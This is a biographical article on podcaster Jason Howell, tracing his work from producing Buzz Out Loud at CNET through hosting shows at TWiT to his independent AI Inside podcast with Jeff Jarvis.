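# Jason Howell: career from CNET and TWiT to the independent podcast AI Inside

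## Producing podcasts at CNET, 2005 to 2010

Jason Howell is an American technology podcaster. In January 2024 he and the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis launched AI Inside, a weekly podcast on artificial intelligence, which Howell publishes through his own company, Yellowgold Studios. Before that he spent most of two decades on shows about phones, gadgets and the companies behind them, first at the technology news and reviews site CNET and then at the podcast network TWiT. *Jason Howell*, his author page at the electronics retailer Micro Center, covers the same three stages of his career, as a producer at CNET, a host at TWiT and the owner of a studio.

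Howell learned much of his trade, following technology news and making it listenable, at CNET between 2005 and 2010. He came to AI as a general technology broadcaster, not as a researcher or a campaigner, and his views on it reflect that background.

### What a podcast producer did

A podcast producer prepares the show, runs the recording and publishes the episode, while the host presents it. In 2005, publishing was the awkward step. Listeners' software finds new episodes by checking the podcast's feed, a public file that lists them. Tom Merritt, the CNET editor who co-hosted the site's daily news podcast, described those years to the interviewer Jeff Dwoskin in about 2023. He said anyone with a computer and a microphone could record a podcast, but they then had to write the feed file themselves and find somewhere to store the audio.

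CNET had once run a radio station, and the old studio still had its microphones, mixing board and soundproofing, so the company's podcasts could sound better than almost anyone else's. But the studio's recording software was designed for radio. Getting an MP3 file out of it took several extra steps, and if the program crashed during a show, the recording was lost. Merritt remembered "going rogue" a few times and arguing that CNET should record the way other podcasters did.

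The editorial work was much lighter. Merritt collected links to the day's stories and emailed them to his co-host, Molly Wood. The two then met in one of their offices and chose which stories to discuss.

Buzz Out Loud made its public debut on 25 April 2005 after a trial phase, according to the Buzz Out Loud Wiki, a reference site about the show. Merritt counts from 30 March, when the trials were already running. The hosts promised about ten minutes a week but ended up making about forty minutes every weekday, and the tagline became "CNET's podcast of indeterminate length". The site Reckoner wrote that Buzz Out Loud had been the network's "big audience-puller" in its introduction to an interview with the hosts of The 404, a rival CNET show.

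By early 2007, the producer's job had grown with the show into something close to running a small daily broadcast. Listeners sent in comments by email and telephone, and the crew read or played some of them on air. The internet provider Earthlink began sponsoring the podcast in November 2005, and by the following spring eleven different advertisements rotated through the middle of the programme. The crew also recorded in front of live audiences at trade fairs, and in January 2007 they streamed video of their sessions from CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas.

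### From audio engineering to the Buzz Out Loud board

Howell had trained for this kind of work, according to the *Jason Howell* page of the Buzz Out Loud Wiki, a fan site. He completed a bachelor's degree in radio and television at San Francisco State University in May 2004, ten years after starting in mass communications at Boise State. He interned at Asphodel Records in San Francisco, focusing on audio engineering, and later came to CNET's podcasts from ZDNet, another technology site. The page footnotes the internship but gives no reference for the ZDNet job, and it mixes quite a few jokes in with its dates, so these details should be treated with some caution. It also lists eight techno releases between 2004 and 2007 on which Howell appeared as Raygun, which would mean he worked with recorded sound outside his job as well.

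When TWiT hired Howell, it said he had started at CNET in 2005, while the wiki gives 21 May 2007 as the date he joined Buzz Out Loud as producer. Both can be true, because he may have started in 2005 at ZDNet, which CNET's parent company had owned since 2000, and that job could fairly count as time at CNET. This is a guess, because the wiki gives no date for the ZDNet job.

Howell replaced Veronica Belmont, who produced the show and also spoke on it. They overlapped for two months, when Howell helped prepare episodes while Belmont kept running the audio board, which sets each microphone's level, and editing the recordings. She left CNET on 20 July 2007, and he took over the audio.

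Other sources support Belmont's half of this account. TWiT's *Veronica Belmont* lists producing, engineering and co-hosting Buzz Out Loud among her jobs at CNET, and socalTECH's *Mahalo Loses High Profile Video Blog Host* (2008), a trade report, describes her as the show's former producer and co-host. The best support for Howell's half is a joke in the show's notes. On 7 January 2008, the first day of that year's CES, the crew lost about ten minutes of the show. They titled the episode "New rule: Press 'record'" and added in the notes, preserved in Buzz Out Loud Wiki's *Episode Guide January 2008*, that Jason was not to blame. The joke makes sense only if pressing record was normally Howell's job, which suggests that he was recording the show within six months of Belmont's departure, though it does not confirm the exact day in July.

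Howell moved gradually from producing to co-hosting. According to the wiki, he first officially co-hosted on episode 596, on 2 November 2007, when Merritt was on holiday and Howell joined Wood for what they called the "Jollycast". The recording would confirm or correct this, and volunteers at the Buzztown Archive have been putting old episodes back online since 2021.

Howell's later role on Buzz Out Loud is better documented. CNET's press release for the launch of CNET Live, a site that streamed video of CNET podcasts alongside a chat room, named the show's hosts as Merritt, Howell and "an all-star cast of CNET editors". The release is dated 16 June without a year, but it is almost certainly from 2009, because Wood stepped down as regular co-host that January and returned in February 2010, and Merritt had left by June 2010. CNET was therefore advertising Howell as a host of the daily news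 show within about two years of his taking over its audio.

The same release lists seven podcasts for the new site, each 20 to 60 minutes long, with two or three live shows every weekday. An operation of that size needed people who could run live video as well as edit sound, and TWiT later credited Howell with making most of CNET's video and audio output.

By the time he left CNET, Howell also had his own show, Android Atlas Weekly, about Google's phone operating system. TWiT described him as its co-creator and host. The show probably started after CNET's 2009 list, which does not include it, although CNET presented the list as a selection. In March 2011, about six months after leaving CNET, he began hosting All About Android at TWiT.

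### The move to TWiT

Merritt was the first to leave CNET, on 14 May 2010. He told Dwoskin that CNET, by then part of the broadcaster CBS, had become so bureaucratic about outside projects that he needed a lawyer's approval for every new show. TWiT's founder, Leo Laporte, agreed to let him do as he liked in his spare time.

TWiT was then five years old. Laporte, a radio and television presenter who had worked with Merritt at the cable channel TechTV, owned the company and ran it from Petaluma, north of San Francisco. It was named after its main show, This Week in Tech, a Sunday round table on the news. When the company announced Merritt's hiring that April, it said the show had an audience of 175,000 and that it produced 20 live shows a week (TWiT, 2010). In a speech the previous October, Laporte had said that TWiT had annual revenue of $1.5 million and costs of about $350,000. The company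 aimed to become a technology channel that broadcast around the clock.

Howell followed in the autumn. According to the wiki, he announced the move at the start of the Buzz Out Loud episode of 7 September 2010, and his last day at CNET was 24 September. In an announcement now undated on its site, TWiT called him "the key piece" in developing the 24-hour network. By this time the company counted 30 live shows a week, 50% more than in April, which helps to explain why it wanted a production specialist.

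In its announcement, TWiT said Howell was leaving two posts at CNET, producer of Buzz Out Loud and director of all podcast production. It added that he had produced, edited and published most of CNET's live and downloadable shows. Of his next job, Howell said only that he looked forward to producing "fresh content with Tom Merritt once again". Merritt reprinted the announcement on his blog and added in an introduction that Howell would produce Tech News Today, the daily news programme Merritt had started at TWiT in June. A later profile on TWiT's *All About Android* page gave Howell's starting role as technical director and producer.

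Laporte said Howell would bring "perspective and experience that will benefit us greatly". Merritt called him "a pioneer in podcasting" who "created CNET's podcast approach from scratch" at a time when few outlets were podcasting.

### Did Howell build CNET's podcasts "from scratch"?

This cannot be right if it refers to Buzz Out Loud. The show had been running for two years before Howell became its producer, and Belmont ran the audio board until July 2007. The two founding hosts, Merritt and Wood, disagree about whose idea the show was, but neither credits Howell. Merritt told Dwoskin that he had pressed for a podcast in the autumn of 2004 with Mark Larkin, who later ran CNET's video arm, and a colleague named James Kim, and that the company did not act until 2005. Wood wrote in her farewell to CNET, reposted by the blog dynatechnologynews (2013), that the general manager, Candy Meyers,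 had suggested that she and Merritt do a podcast.

TWiT's own pages also credit other people. In the sentence before the "from scratch" quotation, the announcement says Howell and Merritt developed CNET's early podcast strategy together. TWiT's *Molly Wood* describes Wood as the "online media pioneer" who co-created the show. Merritt's CV lists "Director of podcasting for CNET.com" among his roles there, a title very close to the one TWiT gave Howell. Neither title comes with dates. The two men may have held the post one after the other, or one may have been responsible for the programmes and the other for the studio.

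On a more generous reading, an "approach" to podcasting could mean the routines a company needs to record, edit, stream and publish many shows on time, rather than the first show itself. CNET went from one weekly ten-minute recording in 2005 to live video every weekday in 2009, and the posts Howell held make him a good candidate for having worked out much of how to do that. The wiki's account of him is almost entirely about Buzz Out Loud and has little on his work between 2005 and May 2007. If he was setting up other podcasts in those years, Merritt would have had good reason to praise him for it, though "from scratch" would still be generous because Merritt, Wood and Belmont were already making a show at CNET.

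The quotation comes from one of TWiT's two hiring announcements of 2010, which followed a template. Both contain, word for word, Laporte's line about TWiT as "a place where great content creators could come". In April, Laporte spoke of Merritt's "insight and talent" and the goal of a 24-hour network; in the autumn, Merritt used the same phrase about Howell and mentioned the same goal. Both announcements gave TWiT's output as "more than 40 hours" of live programming a week, although the number of shows had risen by half. Merritt had worked beside Howell for three years and may well have meant every word, but the sentence reads as if somebody drafted it for him, or at least tidied it up.

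TWiT's announcement that it had hired Howell is decent evidence for his posts and dates. CNET and listeners of *Buzz Out Loud* knew who produced it and could have objected to a false title, and the wiki's dates for his departure fit the move. The announcement is weaker evidence for how much credit he deserves, because TWiT was introducing a new employee to an audience it hoped would follow him and had no reason to share the praise with his former colleagues at a competitor. TWiT's later *All About Android* profile, which says Howell directed CNET's podcast operations, adds little because it repeats the company's earlier description.

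Howell talked about these years for about an hour on the interview podcast *I Am Spartacus* in 2011. He did so again in May 2024 with Merritt on *Techsploder*, Howell's own interview show, where the topics included the creation of *Buzz Out Loud*. The published notes to the two conversations don't address the question of credit. The written evidence suggests that by September 2010 Howell had taken over a successful show from its first producer, become one of its voices, and ended up in charge of making most of what CNET put out.

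## Producer and host at TWiT, 2010 to 2023

Howell joined TWiT to run other people's shows. TWiT's staff page lists his jobs on Tech News Today, Merritt's daily news show, as technical director, producer and "eventually" host. A technical director works in the control room, switching between cameras and remote guests during the recording. The show's 79th episode, *Chips Are Like Strippers*, came out on 21 September 2010, just before he arrived.

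As on Buzz Out Loud, Howell was soon speaking on the show he produced. On his blog, Merritt listed himself, Sarah Lane, Iyaz Akhtar and Howell as the hosts of episode 610 in October 2012. Eleven months later, *TNT 841* (Merritt, 2013) listed only Merritt, Lane and Howell. These lists show that Howell was on air, but not how much he talked or whether he was still running the recording as well.

At the end of 2013 TWiT replaced Merritt, who had moved to Los Angeles and was anchoring over Skype. Leo Laporte wrote on TWiT's site that the programme needed an anchor in the studio. TWiT gave the relaunched Tech News Today to Mike Elgan and Sarah Lane, and made Howell one of five presenters of a second news show, Tech News 2Night, which began on 13 January 2014 (TWiT, 2013).

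Howell became the main host two years later, when Elgan left to write and travel. TWiT's *Tech News Today in 2016* (2015) introduced Howell and Megan Morrone as the new hosts from 4 January 2016. TWiT merged its two daily news shows at the same time, so the pair took over all of its daily news, live at 4 p.m. every weekday. In the timetable with TWiT's *2016 Programming Changes* (2015), Howell's other show, All About Android, started an hour later on Tuesdays.

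This promotion probably explains why biographies differ on how long he was at the network. When Laporte announced the layoffs of December 2023 on TWiT's site, he wrote that Howell had been with the network for 13 years. Howell's profile at Digital Trends, a technology site he writes for, lists him as "a principal host and producer" at TWiT from 2016 to 2023. It places his work at CNET's parent company "prior to TWiT", so a reader would naturally conclude that he changed employers in 2016.

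Laporte's count is correct for Howell's employment, which ran from autumn 2010 to December 2023. The profile's starting year of 2016 makes sense only as the year Howell became a lead host of the daily news. Even then, the profile is imprecise, because it lists All About Android among the shows of those seven years, though he had hosted it since 2011.

### Producing for Laporte, and standing in for him

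Howell also produced This Week in Tech, This Week in Google and Security Now, all of which Laporte hosted or co-hosted. The staff page doesn't give dates for these three jobs. Laporte called him "my producer" in the layoff announcement. Howell's work as a producer is the hardest part of his career to document, because a producer makes most decisions before the recording, such as dropping a story or picking one guest over another, and nobody published those. TWiT's archive records who spoke, when and about what, and includes transcripts for recent years.

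Howell sometimes hosted, and his choices are easier to see in those episodes. He had few choices to make on Security Now, because the programmer Steve Gibson brings nearly all the material. In *Transcript of Episode #843*, published by Gibson's company, GRC, Howell opens by saying he is filling in for Laporte and then lists what Gibson will cover.

A substitute host had more freedom on This Week in Tech. Howell hosted it on 16 April 2023, in the third week of an absence by Laporte, and in TWiT's *This Week in Tech Episode 923 Transcript* (2023) he explains how he put the panel together. He had already booked Dan Patterson, a reporter who had just lost his job at a cybersecurity company. He then added Jason Hiner, the editor in chief of ZDNet, and finally Ant Pruitt, a TWiT colleague who had worked with both of them. Howell hadn't known that Patterson was about to start writing for Hiner,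 which left him with half a panel from one publication. The conversation was friendly, but it probably didn't include the widest range of opinion.

Howell told the panel he had nearly opened with artificial intelligence, but "I feel like every show starts with AI these days". He began instead with Notes, a Twitter-like feature from the newsletter company Substack, and promised to get to AI later. The episode was still titled "Intelligence explosion", a term for the idea that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable than humans. In his introduction, he described governments hurrying to put "guardrails" around AI and asked whether that was warranted.

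Howell went first to Patterson, the panellist who published on Substack, and asked whether Notes threatened Twitter, then answered before Patterson could: "My guess is no". Later he criticised Twitter's temporary block on Substack links as reactive, but pointed out that people had predicted the service's ruin ever since Elon Musk bought it and it was still running. He also said he might be the wrong audience for Notes, since he neither wrote nor regularly read newsletters there. This is fairly typical of his hosting, in which he gives his opinions early but tentatively and readily mentions what he hasn't tried.

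TWiT warns that software produced these transcripts, and they contain errors. Howell tells Patterson he thinks he left CNET in September 2010, which agrees with the other evidence, but within the same few lines the transcript gives his employer as "CED" and "cnn". The recording is the better source when the exact wording matters.

### All About Android, 2011 to 2023

All About Android was the show most closely identified with Howell, and the one he hosted longest. It began on 28 March 2011 with Howell, Ron Richards and Eileen Rivera as hosts, according to TWiT's history of the programme. Richards, who had co-founded a comic-book website and later ran a company that connects pinball machines to the internet, stayed until the show ended. The third host changed several times. The developer and entrepreneur Gina Trapani followed Rivera and left in 2015. The technology journalist Florence Ion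 co-hosted from September 2015 to September 2021, and Huyen Tue Dao, a professional Android developer since 2011, joined in January 2022.

Each week the hosts covered Android news, new phones and apps, and then listeners' questions. TWiT called the show an "Android happy hour (and a half)". From September 2017, when Google named a version of Android after the Oreo biscuit, the hosts also tasted a different flavour of Oreo every week.

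Many guests had made the products the show discussed, including the developers of popular apps such as Nova Launcher and Pocket Casts, and senior people from Google's Android team such as Hiroshi Lockheimer and Dave Burke. In May 2023 the show interviewed Burke and his colleague Sameer Samat at Google's campus two hours after the keynote of the company's annual conference, according to the introduction to TWiT's *All About Android 630 Transcript* (2023). TWiT's *All About Android 631 Transcript* (2023) records the following week's episode, which was about developer tools and again featured guests from Google. This access attracted listeners who wanted to know how Android worked, but it also meant that the show depended on the company it covered for some of its best guests.

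The show ended four weeks later with TWiT's *Hall of Fame* (2023), released on 20 June 2023, which picked the best Android hardware and apps since the beginning. Ion came back for the episode, and its podcast feed entry, TWiT's *AAA 635* (2023), credits her with Howell, Richards and Dao. If TWiT numbered the episodes consecutively, the hosts made 635 in about 638 weeks, so they hardly ever missed a week.

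TWiT's notice, *All About Android Bids Farewell*, thanked the contributors and promised new shows but gave no reason for ending the show. Lisa Laporte, the company's chief executive, explained the decision in emailed answers to questions from Hot Pod, The Verge's newsletter about the audio business.

Hot Pod's *Why TWiT cancelled two beloved tech podcasts* is an undated newsletter issue, but it almost certainly came out on Friday 30 June 2023, ten days after the last episode. Its writer had covered the cancellations "yesterday", along with TWiT's new advertising partnership, which Libsyn (2023) announced on Wednesday 28 June. The issue went to paying subscribers just before the Fourth of July weekend and included a round-up of end-of-week announcements.

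Laporte said downloads of All About Android had "diminished significantly over the last two years". She attributed this to "Android not being as interesting as it once was" and called a dwindling audience "a sign to pivot". TWiT had cancelled Pruitt's show, Hands-On Photography, at the same time. She was unsure of the cause in that case but suggested that the field was crowded.

Money was also tight. TWiT earned 90% of its gross revenue from advertising and 10% from Club TWiT, its paid membership. TWiT (2023) told listeners that advertising had been slow since the previous year.

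Laporte's account of the decline is plausible, and she had the numbers, but her theory about its cause is a guess, as her own "I believe" suggests. She also told Hot Pod that all TWiT's shows were soft in 2023 "after significant growth last year". If that growth was in listeners, All About Android was already shrinking while the rest of the network expanded, which would be a fair reason to single it out. But she gave no download figures for the show, although the newsletter had asked how its numbers compared with the others, and TWiT's archive doesn't have them either. She was slightly wrong about the length of the run, which was just over 12 years, not 13.

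TWiT was still launching shows as it closed others. Laporte listed several recent launches, including This Week in Space, which she said was thriving, and another show in preparation. But Howell had lost the programme he helped found, and that December TWiT laid off him, Pruitt and others. Howell later returned to the programme's subject with the podcast Android Faithful.

### Tech News Weekly and the reporter as guest

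By then Howell's main job was Tech News Weekly. TWiT had created the show in 2017 by cutting Tech News Today from five episodes a week to one and renaming it, with Howell and Morrone staying on as hosts. The first episode came out on Thursday 5 October 2017, according to TWiT's *Welcome to Tech News Weekly!* (2017). A weekly show can't compete on speed, so each episode relied on two or three interviews with journalists who had covered the big stories or people involved in them. As part of the same changes, Howell joined the rotating hosts of Triangulation, TWiT's interview programme.

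Morrone left in 2019 and Mikah Sargent took her place, according to TWiT's *Tech News Weekly*. Sargent had been an editor at the publisher Mobile Nations and a regular contributor to TWiT from Missouri. TWiT hired him as a full-time host and producer and brought him to California at the end of July. He and Howell hosted the show together for more than four years, and Sargent continued alone after Howell left.

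The episode of 9 November 2023, about a month before the layoffs, is a good example of the partnership. In TWiT's *Tech News Weekly 311 Transcript* (2023), each man has one interview and one story. Sargent opens by interviewing Nathan Grayson, of the new site Aftermath, about trade unions in the video game industry, and Howell doesn't join in until the end. Howell then reviews Google's Pixel Watch 2, Sargent describes a wearable AI device, and Howell closes with an interview about OpenAI. They interrupt each other freely during the stories but not during the interviews. Between segments, Howell reads two advertisements and Sargent reads one. This was part of the job at TWiT, which sold sponsors on long readings by its hosts that were not recorded in advance.

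The watch review shows how Howell judges a product. He had worn the watch for a couple of weeks, and he starts by admitting that he always stops wearing such devices after reviewing them. He likes the battery life and the continuous heart-rate display, but the stress alerts missed moments when he knew he was stressed. It also bothered him that Google had no way to repair a damaged watch, especially because the curved glass was unprotected.

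He applied much the same test to the AI Pin, a $699 badge from the company Humane that let its wearer talk to a chatbot without a phone. Sargent worried that such systems confidently give wrong answers. Howell therefore asked what time he would save if the pin booked an important meeting and he then had to check that it had done so correctly. He compared this to ordering goods by voice through Amazon's assistant and then having to confirm the purchase by hand. Yet he had no doubt that such devices would become much more mainstream at some point, and he thought they might be what follows the smartphone. A minute later he was less sure, recalling that people had said similar things about the metaverse.

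In the closing interview, which lasted about 15 minutes, Howell spoke with Stephen Shankland of CNET, who had attended OpenAI's first developer conference that Monday. Howell first asked about the mood in the room, then whether this was OpenAI's "iPhone moment", a comparison from Shankland's article. Shankland thought AI would be bigger than the Apple Watch but not as big as phones. They then discussed the main announcement, GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for one task with written instructions and their own files. Howell found the name confusing. Shankland agreed and said he called them apps.

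Howell, who had covered the announcement live with Jeff Jarvis, based his best question on his own use of chatbots. They often gave him "a surface level answer" that he could have improved on with some research, so he asked whether a GPT would go deeper or whether that would depend on how much material its maker put in. Shankland said such systems produce text that is "plausible, but not necessarily true", and that nobody yet knew how much weight a GPT would give to the added files. Howell then asked how OpenAI would keep its planned store of GPTs safe and trustworthy. Shankland replied that reporters had pressed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for details but had not received concrete answers.

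Howell did not pursue that point and moved on to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's new model, which he introduced as faster, more capable and cheaper. Shankland corrected him, saying it was cheaper but not yet faster. The exchange shows a benefit of having a reporter as the guest, because Shankland had no product to sell and could say plainly what was missing. The drawback is that Howell had nobody from OpenAI to press when the company had no answer about its store. Throughout, he asked what the product does, how hard it is to use and whether to believe it, as a careful buyer would. Howell did not ask about copyright, which Shankland brought up himself, and neither of them raised jobs or the longer-term dangers of AI.

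## The 2023 layoff and the move to independent podcasting

When Howell interviewed Shankland about OpenAI in November 2023, he had already been hosting another show, AI Inside, for several months. The show was entirely about artificial intelligence. TWiT released it only to Club TWiT members and numbered the episodes as betas, the software industry's word for versions that users try before the official release.

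TWiT released the fifth beta episode, *Tokens* (2023), on 10 August and the nineteenth on 30 November, a pace of nearly one a week. At that pace, the trial would have begun in early July, about three weeks after the last All About Android.

### The beta episodes

The episodes generally covered a few news stories, followed by an interview or a lesson. In August, the developer Mike Wolfson joined Howell for a lesson on tokens. Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model then predicts which token should come next. Howell and Wolfson also discussed OpenAI's tokenizer, a tool that shows visitors how this software divides the text they type. They covered news stories as well, such as what Zoom's new terms of service meant for its customers' data.

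Wolfson returned on 19 October for TWiT's *Transformers Explained!* (2023). The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models. It lets a model weigh each token against the others in a passage, so it can treat "bank" differently next to "river" than next to "loan". Wolfson did the explaining. Howell's recommendation that week was Song Starter, a tool from the music company BandLab.

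Two weeks earlier, TWiT's *Responsible AI in the Newsroom* (2023) featured Aimee Rinehart, senior product manager for AI strategy at the Associated Press. The subject was closer to Howell's own profession, and he returned to it in the second week of the independent show.

TWiT still keeps the beta episodes in a members' feed, but anyone can read the titles, guests and short summaries. The summaries give a fair idea of the format but include very little of what Howell himself argued.

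### Jeff Jarvis joins

By the nineteenth beta episode, TWiT's *OpenAI's Milestone Moment* (2023), Howell had a co-host, Jeff Jarvis, who writes about how technology changes media. Laporte introduces Jarvis in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 877 Transcript* (2026) as an emeritus professor of journalistic innovation at the City University of New York's graduate school of journalism. The show's page on the podcast app Fountain, *AI Inside*, mentions his books *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* and *The Web We Weave* and his blog, BuzzMachine. His next book, *Hot Type*, is a history of the Linotype, a typesetting machine.

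Howell and Jarvis knew each other from This Week in Google, which Howell produced and where Jarvis was a long-time panellist. In TWiT's *This Week in Google 711, Transcript*, Howell stands in for Laporte and says he has built the episode from "all of Jeff's recommendations". The panel discusses the newly announced price of American football on YouTube TV, so the episode probably dates from April 2023, some months before Howell and Jarvis shared a show.

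Their guest on the members' show on 30 November was the technology journalist Reed Albergotti. ChatGPT was a year old that day, and Sam Altman had just returned to OpenAI after the board removed him. They also discussed Microsoft's place on OpenAI's board, Amazon's new chatbot and a video generator called Pika. Days later, Howell hosted the public show This Week in Tech and discussed much the same stories with a different panel, according to the newsletter TWiT (2023) sent on 4 December.

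### The layoff

Howell lost his job that same week or very soon after. Laporte wrote in TWiT's *A Heartfelt Farewell* that he and Lisa Laporte had "yesterday" laid off Howell, Ant Pruitt and Victor Bognot, who had been an editor there for a decade.

The notice is undated, but TWiT included it in its newsletter of Monday 11 December, so the layoffs happened no later than Sunday 10 December. Howell was still presenting Tech News Weekly on Thursday 7 December, and TWiT's *Tech News Weekly 314 Transcript* (2023) includes an early promise of "really big news" at the end of the show. If the news was his departure, he knew by then, and the layoff probably fell on 6 or 7 December. The trade newsletter Podnews was at least a day late when its 12 December issue captioned a photograph of him as "one of the layoffs announced today".

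Laporte gave a purely financial reason. He wrote that podcasting had suffered since the start of the pandemic because there were far more podcasts and fewer advertisers. TWiT had once employed as many as 30 people, not counting hosts, and made more than 30 shows. By December 2023 it had half the staff and half the shows, and it needed to cut three more people to avoid losing money.

In an appeal to listeners about its goals for 2024, TWiT (2023) said it had hoped to sign up 10% of its audience for Club TWiT but had reached 1.2% in nearly three years. The club had still halved the first round of layoffs and cancellations. To avoid further cuts, TWiT needed to reach 5% by 2025 and meet its advertising targets.

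Leo Laporte traced the trouble to the beginning of the pandemic, but Lisa Laporte had spoken of growth in 2022. Audiences may have grown while advertising money fell, or 2022 may have been a good year in a long decline. Neither published accounts that would show which is true.

The notice also gives only the employer's side, explaining why TWiT had to save money but not why it chose these three people. Pruitt and Howell had both lost shows in June, which could have made them easier to let go, though Howell was still presenting Tech News Weekly every Thursday and making AI Inside. Laporte praised all three and asked readers to offer them work. He added that Howell might want to continue "the AI show and his Android work elsewhere", and that TWiT had encouraged him to do so. This meant Howell could approach the same listeners with the same subject without a dispute over who owned the idea.

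Howell wrote in *What's NEXT for Jason Howell?*, a newsletter that survives in a repost, that TWiT had let him go "amidst a tumultuous climate for podcasting and advertising" and that they had parted "on great terms". He promised to say more about his years there in the following days. He asked readers to subscribe to his free newsletter and, if they could, to support him with monthly payments on Patreon, starting at $5. He couldn't yet tell them what they would be paying for, and admitted that this was "a bit vague" and that he was excited and terrified.

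The two accounts agree about the cause, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Howell knew only what TWiT chose to tell him about its reasons, and he was about to depend on the goodwill of an audience that liked Laporte.

### AI Inside becomes a public show

About six weeks later, *AI Inside* had its own podcast feed. Howell and Jarvis released a minute-and-a-half trailer on 17 January 2024 and the first full episode on 24 January. They kept the name from the trial but restarted the episode numbering at one. The trailer advertised a weekly look at how people use and abuse AI, on topics including newsrooms, art and copyright, disinformation and productivity.

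The first guest was Rich Skrenta of the Common Crawl Foundation, which copies public web pages into a free archive. AI developers have used the archive to train language models, and by early 2024 some news publishers wanted their pages removed. Skrenta and the hosts discussed copyright, fair use and whether AI has a "right to read" what people can read. They also raised the concern that restrictions would leave only large companies able to build models, because small companies rely on public archives for data they can't afford to buy.

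The subject suited Jarvis, who had recently testified at a Senate hearing on AI and described the hearing at the start of the programme. Howell was interested in gadgets, and the programme ended with the Rabbit R1, a small AI device that had appeared at CES that month.

A week later they interviewed Sven Størmer Thaulow, the chief data and technology officer of the Norwegian media group Schibsted, about building a language model in Norwegian. Thaulow described how Schibsted used AI to write headlines, and they discussed whether American publishers might build a model together. In both weeks the hosts focused on AI in publishing, a business they knew well.

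*AI Inside* reached episode 129 on 27 May 2026, slightly more than one episode for each week since its launch, because the hosts released some interviews separately from the weekly news discussion. Podbean lists five more episodes between 23 July and 19 August 2026, all weekly news programmes. The last of these is the most recent dated evidence that the show was running.

### Yellowgold Studios and its income

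The name Yellowgold Studios comes from the one Howell uses for his music. The AI Inside feed lists the company as copyright holder and Howell as owner. The operation seems very small. The notes to the 27 May 2026 episode still contain the instruction "Guest: NAME (if any, eliminate if none)", a template line that somebody forgot to delete. At TWiT, Howell had worked with editors and fellow producers who might have caught it.

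AI Inside earns money from listeners and advertisers, as TWiT did. Patreon supporters get ad-free versions of the show, access to a private chat server, and T-shirts and stickers. Everyone else hears advertisements, some of which the distributor's software inserts when a listener downloads the episode. These advertisements can differ between downloads, so the notes include a warning that the time codes may be slightly off.

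Howell also sells sponsorships. Your360 AI sponsored three episodes of *AI Inside* in January 2026, according to the show notes on Play Podcasts, with a 10% discount for listeners who used the code INSIDE. Airia, which sells AI software to businesses, sponsored the next eight, from 4 February to 26 March. The notes for the two episodes after that list no sponsor.

An earlier arrangement went further. Rephonic's *AI Inside* lists an entry from about late 2025 in which Howell "recommends" the podcast *Smart Talks with IBM*, which paid for the episode, according to the same notes. He disclosed the payment, but the recommendation was an advertisement, much like those he had read at TWiT. The conflict of interest is greater on AI Inside because its sponsors and subjects come from the same industry. There is at least one sign that IBM's money did not keep bad news about the company off the programme.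 The hosts' list of stories for 25 February 2026 included a 13% fall in IBM's share price after Anthropic announced a new programming tool.

Howell had been making a short weekday programme, AI Inside Daily, for the show's patrons. On 12 May 2026 he put one episode, nearly 13 minutes long, into the main feed as an introduction. From 25 May the daily show moved to the $5 tier on Patreon, with its own feed. Rephonic's *AI Inside Daily (for Patrons)* describes it as a five-minute news summary with some opinion. Paying patrons get it from Monday to Friday, and free members get the Friday episode.

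The Friday edition was still running in August 2026, when Howell used an episode to advertise a sale on Patreon subscriptions. Howell hosts the daily show himself, though Jarvis has been a guest. He knew the routine from making weekday news shows at CNET and then at TWiT, but he had colleagues to share the work at both.

Public records do not show what Howell earns from this work. He has not published how many patrons pay or what his sponsors pay, and how he and Jarvis divide the money is also private. The long run of episodes shows that the arrangement has been sustainable for more than two years, but not whether AI Inside could support him without his other work.

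### Android Faithful, Techsploder and writing

Howell's other work includes Android Faithful, a podcast with the same four presenters as the final All About Android. It belongs to the podcast network of Tom Merritt's Daily Tech News Show, according to his Digital Trends profile.

Android Faithful announced its website in episode 43, just before Google's developer conference in May 2024. If the show was weekly, it would have started in the summer of 2023, while Howell still worked at TWiT, so his former co-hosts may have started it without him. In episode 46 the hosts interviewed John Maletis, the Google vice-president in charge of ChromeOS, so the new show had kept some of the old one's access to Google.

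Techsploder was more his own project. Howell used the name for a YouTube channel, an interview podcast and a newsletter, all about people's experience of technology more than its specifications. PodM8 lists 26 podcast episodes. They came out almost every week from June to September 2024, with guests such as his former TWiT colleague Sarah Lane and the priest and broadcaster Robert Ballecer, but there was only one in October and two in the first two months of 2025. The newest episode on Apple Podcasts, an interview with a video creator called Valentin, is from the summer of 2025, so the podcast had probably lapsed by late 2026.

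Reletter lists 49 issues of the free *Techsploder Newsletter*, and the latest ones shown seem to date from autumn 2024. Several were titled "AI Insight". Howell wrote one of these a few hours after recording AI Inside with Jarvis and used it to send readers to the episode.

Howell also writes for other publishers. His ten articles at Digital Trends are mostly reviews and first impressions of phones, watches and earphones, several from trade fairs in early 2025. One is about a translation device that can imitate its owner's voice. Micro Center published his 2025 gift guide for people who make videos and podcasts. Howell knows that equipment well, but a shop's gift guide is meant to sell products, so it is likely to be less critical than his reviews.

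There is less evidence that these projects are active in late 2026 than there is for AI Inside. The Digital Trends profile describes Android Faithful and Techsploder as current, but the articles beneath it are from 2025.

### Returning to TWiT

Laporte had predicted in the layoff notice that Howell would appear on TWiT's shows "from time to time", and he did. Castbox's *Total Jason (Audio)*, a listing of Howell's TWiT appearances, includes an October 2024 episode of Tech News Weekly in which he explained the release of Android 15 to his former co-host, Mikah Sargent. Merritt also had him back as a co-presenter in March 2025, and they discussed Howell's move to independent work along with the day's news in Daily Tech News Show's *Big Design Changes Coming to iOS and macOS* (2025).

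TWiT meanwhile returned to AI, the subject Howell had taken with him. It turned *This Week in Google* into *Intelligent Machines* and kept the old episode numbers. The show's listed hosts are Laporte, Paris Martineau and Jarvis, so Jarvis works on two competing AI podcasts, both published on Wednesdays. TWiT charges $5 a month for *Intelligent Machines* without ads, the same price as Howell's daily tier on Patreon.

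## What Howell says about AI on AI Inside

In most weeks, Howell and Jarvis go through the news on AI Inside. The episodes they had made by the end of May 2026 had a median length of 1 hour 7 minutes. Episodes start with a few long discussions and often finish with a "speed round" of short items. On 27 May 2026, they spent nearly 23 minutes on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI and about 40 seconds on AI agents that trade shares for customers of the broker Robinhood.

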